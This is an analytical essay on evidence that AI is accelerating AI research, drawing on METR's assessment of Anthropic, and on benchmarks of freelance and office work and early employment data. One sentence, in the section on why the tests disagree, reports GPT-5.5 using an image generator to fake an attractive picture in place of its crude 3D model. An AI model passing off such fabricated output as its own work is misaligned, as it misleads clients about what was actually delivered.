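The most detailed outside examination of such records is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to it from August 12 to October 29. The team interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and studied data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

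METR saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests for data. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access was still better than METR had expected.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

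### How the capability index works

The main public evidence for this estimate is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score per model. A guide to the method, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes Anthropic's version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The method comes from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. In its usual form the theory gives a model's chance of success as:

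*p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))*

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the test's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. The fitting procedure finds the abilities and difficulties that together best reproduce the known scores. A model does not need to take every test, and the index can keep rising after old tests saturate, as long as some models have taken both old and new tests.

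To detect acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divide the later slope by the earlier one. Using October 2025 as the date, METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast afterward as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It excludes the choice of models and the assumptions behind the scale, which matter a good deal because the index has no natural unit. Assuming that the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty makes recent models' gains, and so the acceleration, look larger. METR tried several assumptions about how difficulty is distributed and got ratios from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

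The ratio also falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of its apparent acceleration an error. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would exaggerate their earlier progress and make 1.4 too low. The published data don't show which explanation is right.

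### A jump or a new trend

A few months of high scores could reflect a single jump, after which progress returns to its old pace. Anthropic's results from earlier in 2026 looked rather like this. The company estimated its previous trend at about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend line, putting it about five months ahead, but the later Claude Opus 4.7 scored only one point above.

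With the unreleased models included, a lasting change looks more likely. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could still fit a single step up at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress, but that the internal models rule this out. Including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with a Claude Haiku model.

The choice of baseline can also mislead. Anthropic progressed rather slowly for a while before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper. But the wider field had already sped up by then. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its public index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, just after METR's baseline starts. If Anthropic's models followed the same pattern, the company's current pace is about twice an already high rate.

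That earlier acceleration was nearly as large as the one METR found at Anthropic, but it happened when AI could do very little AI research. Epoch AI links it to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also reports that several curves fit the data well and that one of the four measures showed no acceleration. A steeper slope is therefore weak evidence that AI is improving itself unless other evidence points to AI as the cause.

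### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that about 80 percent of the current acceleration is due to AI, and stressed that the figure is very uncertain. On that guess, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase in pace from 1.0 to about 2.0, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2.0 ÷ 1.2). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) get the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They put Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's well-known scenario of very rapid progress, and moved their own forecasts for automated AI research forward to 2027.

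The next table applies the same 80 percent to the figures that would not have surprised METR.

| Overall pace | Extra pace | Part due to AI | Pace without AI | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 1.06 | 1.2 times |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 times |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.1 times |

The share of a speedup that comes from AI matters as much as the overall pace of progress. If the pace doubled but AI accounted for only half of the increase, progress would be about 1.3 times as fast as it would have been without AI.

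*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined the company's records and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a rival explanation for the acceleration in the index. Larger training runs produce better models, but training compute had been growing for years. Steady growth would have produced a steady rise in the index, so compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started to grow faster.

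In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives figures that fit this conclusion. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates have usually been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as for training finished models, so METR's conclusion about training compute does not by itself rule out faster growth in experiments as a cause.

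The remaining explanations are harder to separate. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. In one of the interviews Brinsa describes, a researcher said that testing an idea used to take a day or two of programming, so staff skipped some experiments, and that they now test far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

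### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling speed

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from METR's result how much faster the researchers themselves must be. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

The argument treats the capability of a model as depending on "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve only the second factor. Suppose algorithms used to contribute a share *s* of the growth in effective compute, and they now improve *m* times as fast while training compute grows as before:

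*overall pace = (1 − s) + s × m*

If better algorithms account for a share *s* of AI progress, algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor of *m* = 1 + 1/*s* for the overall pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two are equally important and the number of experiments stays fixed, labor has to speed up by a factor of *m* squared.

| Share of past growth from algorithms | Algorithms must improve | Researchers must work |
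|---|---|---|
| One half | 3 times as fast | 9 times as fast |
| Two thirds | 2.5 times as fast | 6 times as fast |
| Nine tenths | 2.1 times as fast | 4.5 times as fast |

Cotra assumes that algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which corresponds to the first two rows. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, Cotra estimates four to nine for labor, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work.

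These figures are well above the uplift of 1.3 to 2.8 that code output and software releases supported for spring 2026. Newer models probably explain some of the difference, and what Kaplan said about algorithms could explain more. If algorithms contributed nine tenths of past growth, an uplift of 2.8 would make overall progress 1.6 times as fast, close to the 1.7 that METR's figures imply. If they contributed only half, the same uplift would make overall progress 1.3 times as fast.

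In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. Cotra notes that this closely matches the figure of ten. The match only weakly supports that figure, because staff voted with emoji reactions in a workplace chat, and programmers have overestimated such gains before. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The figure of ten is also sensitive to its assumptions, and Cotra calls it very uncertain. It follows from METR's result only if that result is roughly right and experiments matter about as much as labor.

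### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the purpose was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still disclose that a redaction existed and whether a conclusion depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but added that some redactions were hard even to describe.

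Cotra reports that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the acceleration, and Mowshowitz reports that it also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. These are the two questions on which readers most need evidence. METR found no obvious obstacle that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot check, for example, how it dealt with a shortage of chips for experiments, the main obstacle in Epoch AI's broad-first argument.

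The public index therefore contains only the part of the case that Anthropic allowed METR to show. The complete case may be stronger, but it may also be more ambiguous. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Brinsa notes that readers have to rely on METR's judgment more than METR would like. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said they protected details that could help competitors.

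### Anthropic's own reports and its threshold

METR's earlier reviews are a reason not to take a company's summary of its own evidence at face value. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. The report's staff survey was small and asked coarse questions, and METR considered it little evidence about the overall risk. METR also thought the argument neglected the possibility of research speeding up substantially before AI fully automated it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

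Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

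The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements, and it matters only because Anthropic had set a threshold at 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

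According to Cotra's summary, the version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic must observe *or expect* overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs. In early November, the company warned prospective shareholders that it might soon meet this threshold. Based on the policy and METR's assessment, Cotra judged that it already had.

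On November 10, Anthropic declared in an amended S-1, the document US companies file before selling shares, that the threshold had been met. It based the decision on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. This is compatible with METR's estimate but does not confirm it, since a company can expect a doubling before it has measured one. The declaration is useful as an early indicator, but outsiders cannot test the expectations behind it.

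### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

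By late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Conditions may have changed since October, or he may have meant any AI help with building the next model, which would not contradict the October report. A careful measurement deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, although outsiders can check neither.

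OpenAI has published a good deal about its research, but mostly about its tasks and tools. Bodkin and colleagues list its metrics as output per contributor, the speed of experiments, the use of coding agents, and how often agents succeed or need help on tasks of different lengths. The 46 percent success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks is one of these metrics. None of them measures how fast OpenAI's models improve compared with an earlier period, so they cannot settle the disagreement between Anthropic and DeepMind.

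The two companies' figures on human involvement conflict less than they seem. DeepMind's 88 percent includes every code change that a person steered. Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26 percent of work, but on its scale a person still supervises, corrects and approves that work. DeepMind might therefore count most or all of it as needing a person. Both figures may also count people who contribute very little. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who hardly looks at the code anymore, and argue that approving work without understanding it is meaningless as oversight.

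The difference in pace could still be real. Anthropic's models progressed slowly before late 2025, so Anthropic may have been catching up while DeepMind continued as before. The ratio of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with that. But each company measures itself on its own index, with its own tests, and Anthropic's result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of scale alone. DeepMind's "steady" and METR's "twice as fast" could both describe an industry that has accelerated by about a third. The disagreement about causes is even harder to resolve, because deciding whether a good result came from AI, chips or better organization is partly a matter of judgment.

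A fair comparison would put both companies' models on a single index, with the same starting date and the same break, and date each model from when staff first had it. Both companies would also use the same rules to rate their research on Epoch AI's catalog. If Anthropic's slope still rose much more than DeepMind's, there would be a real difference between the companies.

### What faster progress says about the order

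A doubled pace is evidence that AI helps with AI research, but it doesn't show that narrow abilities are advancing faster than broad ones, because better models may improve at office work too. In the 2025 comparison of time horizons, visual computer use was about two years behind software. If progress doubled in both fields, that lag would shrink to about one year, and employers and governments would have less time to respond.

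Gains concentrated in research and programming would favor the narrow-first order. METR's main finding covers well-specified tasks, and Lorica considers it unclear how well that finding applies to more complex work. Because the AECI draws on hundreds of benchmarks, Anthropic could use the data it already has to compute one slope for AI research and programming and another for everything else. A ratio near 2 for the first group and near 1 for the second would be much better evidence for narrow-first than a ratio of 1.9 for both combined.

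### Models that stay inside the company

Outsiders have a harder time answering all these questions because companies use their best models internally before releasing them, and sometimes instead of releasing them. Bodkin and colleagues give Mythos and GPT-6 Astra as examples of models that companies used internally before the public had access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed, in its August risk report, a model it had no plans to release, identified only as Model 2.

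A constant delay between internal use and release would leave the measured growth rate unchanged but hide more progress when progress is fast. At twice the old pace, a four-month delay hides progress that used to take eight months. A growing delay also lowers the measured growth rate. Suppose a company's models improve twice as fast as before, and the delay grows from two months to five over a year. Twelve months of internal progress then reach the public over 15 months, and outsiders measure 1.6 times the old pace instead of twice. If the company never releases its best models, the public record may show no acceleration.

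Outsiders can look for substitutes, but these have problems too. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth sped up largely because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, made up more of the total, while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year. Combined revenue can accelerate in this way even if every company grows at a constant rate.

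METR avoided the problem by dating each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, including models the company never released. If companies published that date and a score on a common index for each model, outsiders could calculate the true pace of progress, and the companies would reveal little about how they train their models. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model do not require these disclosures. Bodkin and colleagues point out that such rules do not cover the risks of automated research, because a model can help build its successor without ever being released.

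## Testing AI on paid work outside AI research

The comparison also requires measuring what AI can do in design, law, accounting and other ordinary paid work, which AI companies' records don't cover. *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, argues for testing AI on this work directly because employment and productivity figures lag behind AI's abilities.

Researchers test AI on paid work by giving it the kind of assignment a client or employer would give a professional and grading the result. These tests are the right ones to compare with hacking ranges and AI research tests, because they all measure what AI can do rather than how much people use it.

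### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), built by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 projects in 23 of the 64 work categories on the freelance site Upwork. Mazeika and colleagues bought most of them from experienced freelancers, who supplied the brief, its accompanying files and their own finished work. The projects total more than 6,000 hours of work worth about $144,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

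One client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and photorealistic images of it in two kinds of gold. Another wanted a clean floor plan, furniture layouts and bathroom designs made from a scanned plan and some photographs. Others ordered a web game, animated advertisements and an interactive map of happiness statistics.

Three trained evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as what was commissioned. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority says yes. Evaluators agreed 94 percent of the time and needed only about 11 minutes each, partly because early AI work often had glaring faults. They found poor quality in 46 percent of the deliverables, missing parts in 36 percent (some videos ran for 8 seconds instead of the 8 minutes ordered), and corrupted or unusable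 files in 18 percent.

### From 2.5 to about 16 percent

Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that the best automation rate on the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026. The table shows selected results from Scale Labs' official RLI ranking.

| AI system | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% |
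| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The first published figure for Fable 5, 16.1 percent, was based on only the 218 projects that evaluators had judged when the US government restricted access to the model. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the rate would still have been 14.6 percent if Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects. The ranking lists no model newer than Fable 5, so it has no scores for GPT-6 Astra or the other strong models of autumn 2026.

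A percentage cannot keep doubling, since it stops at 100, so the odds of success are a better measure of growth:

*odds = p / (1 − p)*

At 2.5 percent, the odds were 0.025/0.975, or about 1 to 39. At 16.1 percent, they were 0.161/0.839, or about 1 to 5, a 7.5-fold increase. With the revised figure of 15.8 percent, the increase is 7.3-fold. The odds doubled a little faster than once every three months over roughly eight months.

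That rate is quite uncertain because Manus, the starting point, succeeded on only 6 of the 240 projects, so a few lucky or unlucky results would have changed its score a lot. If the projects are a random sample of this kind of work, the true increase in the odds could be from about threefold to eighteenfold. Even the low end is fast growth, with the odds doubling every five months.

### Better models or better software around them

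Some of the rise is probably due to changes in how the researchers ran the models. In 2025 each project had a spending limit of $30, but the AI systems used only $2.34 on average. The researchers' own computer-use software also stopped after an hour by default. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, for the July 2026 results, each model had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and, when needed, a powerful graphics chip. A second AI agent criticized the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

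The software around a model can make a large difference to its score. In the original study, GPT-5 scored 1.7 percent when it worked through typed commands and 0.8 percent when it also operated programs by mouse and keyboard. The Center for AI Safety found the critic especially useful but did not measure its separate effect. The ranking also does not include an old model in the new setup, which would have been the simplest way to measure how much of the improvement came from the models.

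Using the same agent software, Fable 5 had 2.1 times the odds of success of Opus 4.8. Most of that increase must be due to the model, though Fable 5's larger budget may have helped. The remaining 3.5-fold increase in the odds, from Manus to Opus 4.8, combines the effects of better models, better software and more generous limits.

Customers can buy the combination, so which part improved doesn't matter for judging what AI can do today. It does matter for forecasts, because researchers can fix an overly restrictive setup only once. If that fix explains much of the rise, the rise over the next eight months will be smaller.

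### Why these odds do not give a doubling time in hours

METR's formula for time horizons also uses odds. On METR's software tasks, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by about 1.8. If the same ratio held for freelance work, a 7.3-fold rise in the odds would equal 3.3 doublings in eight months, or one every 2.4 months. That would mean AI was improving faster at freelance work than at software.

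The conversion fails because it assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI projects by how long they had taken people and found that success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. METR's formula calculates the number of doublings by dividing the logarithm of the increase in odds by β, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β at 0.3 instead of 0.6, the same results would give a doubling time of 1.2 months. If success rates are flat, β is zero and the formula can't give a doubling time.

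The RLI can therefore show that AI is improving quickly at freelance projects, but its growth rate cannot be compared with METR's 3.6 months to determine which field is improving faster.

### Which projects AI can do

The ranking has no separate rates for software, design or architecture, so it cannot show directly whether AI does best on software projects. The successes in the original study were mostly audio editing, logos and advertisements, report writing and code for interactive charts. AI failed on many projects where it had to view or try out its own work to find faults, such as architecture, web development and games. Some of the web games worked but had graphics below professional standard. How much visual checking a project needs may therefore matter more than whether it is software.

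The projects Manus completed successfully also paid less, on average, than the full set. They made up 2.5 percent of the projects but only 1.2 percent of the available money, or $1,720 of $143,991.

Because of how Mazeika and colleagues chose projects, the 16 percent automation rate probably understates the share of remote work sold on Upwork that AI can do. They left out content writing and similar categories because AI could already do many of those projects. They also left out desktop and mobile app development, whose results their evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser. Much of the remaining work is video, 3D modeling, graphic design and audio.

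### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval covers many more ordinary office jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US output. In each sector, they identified occupations whose tasks are at least 60 percent digital and chose those with the highest total pay. Workers in these 44 occupations, which include editors, compliance officers and real estate brokers, together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI published 220 of them.

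For each public task, an expert in the occupation compares an AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. Two experts agree only 71 percent of the time, so the results for any one occupation are rough. When the test was released in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied on 47.6 percent of tasks. By spring 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 83 percent.

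Later scores on the public tasks are hard to trust. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI, wrote new tasks for the same 44 occupations and kept them private.

| Model | Public GDPval tasks | Mercor's private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

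All five models score lower on the private tasks, by 13 to 27 percentage points. It is more likely that developers trained some models on the public tasks, or on close imitations of them, than that Mercor's tasks are just harder. Harder tasks would not explain why Fable 5 ranks last on the public tasks and first on the private ones. If some models were trained this way, the private scores are a better guide to how the models would do on unfamiliar work.

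The most recent ranking, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points. The points come from comparing models with one another, with one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash set at 1,600. If the scale follows the usual chess rating formula, Opus 5.5 should win about 82 percent of its comparisons with that model. These scores show which model is better but not whether either is as good as a professional.

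### Why the two tests disagree

Opus 4.8 scores 84.5 percent on the public GDPval tasks, 58.9 percent on Mercor's private ones and 8.3 percent on the RLI. All three figures can be right because the tests differ in several ways.

GDPval tasks come with complete and precise instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 percent of their length, leaving out where to find data or how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out what was missing. RLI projects also have written briefs, but many leave a lot to the professional's taste.

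The work products in GDPval are largely documents, spreadsheets and slides, which models can produce by writing text and code. The RLI has far more animation, 3D design and audio, and AI often cannot tell whether such work is good. GPT-5.5 once used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom when its 3D model was a crude, untextured shape.

The RLI also requires whole projects, and an AI that usually succeeds on single tasks can still fail most projects. Suppose a project has ten parts and an AI does each acceptably 85 percent of the time. If the parts are independent and one bad part makes the client reject everything, the AI succeeds on about 20 percent of projects.

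Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 tasks in 55 fields, from reading company accounts to laying out circuit boards, and a program compares each result with a hidden reference answer. Gemini 4 Carbon, the leading model, earns 77.4 percent of the available credit but fully completes only 45.9 percent of the tasks. Opus 5.5 completes 43.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 percent.

The grading method can also affect the results. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the RLI and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. On newer models, the judge gave much higher scores than human graders did: 17.9 percent instead of 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, and 18.8 percent instead of 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8. It mostly ranked the models correctly but passed far too much bad work, because checking a 3D project requires the same skills with professional software that the tested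 models lack. A test of paid work that relies on an AI judge could therefore show rapid automation even if clients would reject much of the work.

The RLI is better than GDPval for judging how near AI is to doing paid work alone, because it applies a client's standard to a whole product. GDPval is better for showing how many occupations contain tasks that AI can already do. Neither result should stand for the whole economy, and an observer who cited only one could argue either that AI research and hacking ability are ahead of economy-wide automation or that they are behind it.

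### Comparing gains in hacking, programming and office work

Snorkel AI lists the best scores on recent tests besides Agents' Last Exam. They range from 17 to 65 percent in software, while the best is 46 percent in legal work, 25 percent in finance and 16 percent in building financial models in spreadsheets. Software has the highest score, but its lowest is below the scores for legal work and finance.

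Gains between two models on the same tests are more informative than scores from different tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores for that model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three kinds of work. The table shows how much the odds of success increased between the two models, if each score is read as a success rate.

| Kind of work | Increase in the odds of success |
|---|---|
| Hacking | 11-fold on recently discovered flaws, 5.8-fold on reverse engineering, 1.7-fold and 1.5-fold on two other tests |
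| Programming | 2.4-fold on database migration, 2.3-fold on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 1.1- to 1.3-fold on three other tests |
| Other professional work | 4.7-fold on computer-aided design, 3.2-fold on business software, 1.6-fold on data science, 1.1- to 1.3-fold on three other tests |

Hacking improved most, with a median gain of about 3.7-fold, compared with about 1.3-fold for programming and 1.4-fold for other professional work. The difference between the last two is too small to be meaningful. OpenAI chose the tests, and the comparison covers only two models from one company. Still, the result fits the sudden jump in hacking ability that AISI observed, and it doesn't suggest that programming is improving faster than office work.

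These scores also depend on the test setup. OpenAI reports 59.3 percent for GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, while Snorkel AI reports 42.6 percent. That gap is larger than GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, and it could be due to different agent software or a different set of tasks.

### Work that the tests leave out

Neither the RLI nor GDPval includes physical work. GDPval tests only digital tasks for nearly all its occupations, so a high score for nurses or police supervisors would not show whether AI can treat a patient or handle an arrest.

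The tests also leave out dealing with people. The RLI excludes projects that require talking to the client, such as tutoring and customer service. It also excludes teamwork and work whose success can only be judged later, such as improving a website's search ranking. Every assignment in the tests comes from an unfamiliar client and ends on delivery, so the AI can't build up what a long-term freelancer knows about a client, such as which instructions to question and what the client disliked last time.

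Much of the work inside an organization depends on unwritten knowledge, the company's own software and confidential records. GDPval excludes all three. Dependence on them may be why even the best models fell short in Hong's tests of everyday work.

A professional is also responsible for the result, which test scores don't measure. Experts reviewed the GDPval tasks that GPT-5 had lost and called about 3 percent of the failures catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. If GPT-5 lost 60 percent of its tasks, about 2 percent of all its work would be catastrophic, or one such mistake every two weeks at five tasks a day. Newer models probably make fewer, but even a large rise in the average score may not show whether the worst mistakes have become rare enough for an employer to accept.

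All these gaps make the tests overstate how much of the economy AI could take over, whereas the RLI's exclusion of writing makes AI look weaker. The missing physical and personal services probably matter more for judging the order of automation, because they employ far more people than freelance writing does.

### Which results would favor each order

If the automation rate stalled at 30 or 40 percent while AI began to run its own research, that would be evidence for the narrow-first order. If the rate was near 90 percent on new projects and AI had similar success in tests inside organizations, but still failed at open-ended research, that would be evidence for the broad-first order.

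The results from summer 2026 do not fit either case yet. Fable 5 failed five out of six freelance projects, but it also failed to invent a useful training method in Epoch AI's test. AI was more advanced at hacking than at freelance work or AI research.

Scores on the RLI are rising fast enough to make a long delay in automating remote work doubtful. If the odds kept doubling at the rate of the first eight months, the best model would reach about 40 percent in December 2026, 50 percent in early 2027 and 90 percent in late 2027. At the slow end of the uncertainty range, it would reach 50 percent in mid-2027 and 90 percent in late 2028. The AI Futures Project forecasts automated AI research in 2027. On those dates, AI would master freelance projects within about a year or two of AI research, and possibly at the same time. The first RLI score for a model from autumn 2026 will help test this projection.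 A score far below 40 percent would mean that growth had slowed or that the more generous setup had produced much of the earlier rise.

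## Reading employment data by occupation

Tests on paid work show what AI can do. Employment data can show whether employers have begun to need fewer people because of it. Total employment also depends on interest rates, immigration and much else, so instead of relying on the total, economists compare occupations in which AI could do many of the tasks with occupations in which it could do few.

### Counting the missing jobs

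The most widely discussed comparison, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million people in the United States. Each occupation's AI exposure score comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate the tasks that O\*NET lists for each occupation. A task counts in full if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would also need additional software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted the occupations into five groups by score, split each group by age and counted the workers every month. They measured changes from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

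The hard part is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without AI. Nobody can observe it, so they use workers of the same age in less exposed occupations as a stand-in. By June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grown by 10 percent in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, there would have been 1.10 times as many as at the start instead of 0.89 times:

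*shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19 percent*

The shortfall had been 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, which suggests the cause isn't a slump in the exposed industries, since that would probably have reduced employment among older workers too. But firms hired fewer young workers in exposed occupations rather than laying more of them off, and a general hiring freeze without layoffs would also hurt newcomers most. Base pay hardly diverged, though the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs.

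The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks the same patterns in a sample of 25,000 firms with 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations. The table gives yearly employment growth from November 2022 to April 2026.

| | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Ages 22 to 25 | −3.8% | +2.0% |

The large employment gap among young workers barely affects the total because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of this sample in November 2022, and about 57 percent of the young workers in the ADP data were in the two most exposed groups. A 19 percent shortfall among those exposed young workers equals a little under 1 percent of all jobs in the sample.

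### Possible uses and actual uses

An exposure score is a judgment about what AI could do in principle. It doesn't depend on which employers later bought AI, so a hiring slump cannot have influenced it. But it also doesn't show whether anyone uses AI for the task, and it doesn't account for changes in demand. If AI halved the time a translation takes and customers then ordered three times as many, translators would have 50% more work than before.

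Records of actual use fill part of that gap. Anthropic sorts conversations with its Claude models by occupational task, and by whether the user hands the task over (automating use) or works through it with the model (assisting use). Brynjolfsson and colleagues put automating use, assisting use and total use into one regression, which estimates how each is linked to employment growth while holding the others fixed. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher in automating use. Assisting use had no significant link with employment for young workers and a slightly positive link for workers over 40.

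Interest rates don't easily explain that pattern, but the tasks people delegate entirely to Claude may also be the ones firms find easiest to send abroad or drop. The usage data also cover only one company's customers, who may use AI differently from other people. However, the decline does not depend on the choice of score, since five other exposure measures show young people's employment in the most exposed group down by 10 to 13 percent since November 2022.

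### Payroll records and household surveys

Payroll records are fast and detailed, but ADP's clients are larger than the average employer and employ more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of firms, which leaves out start-ups. About 30 percent of the records had no job title, so the researchers filled in the occupation from the same worker's other months where they could.

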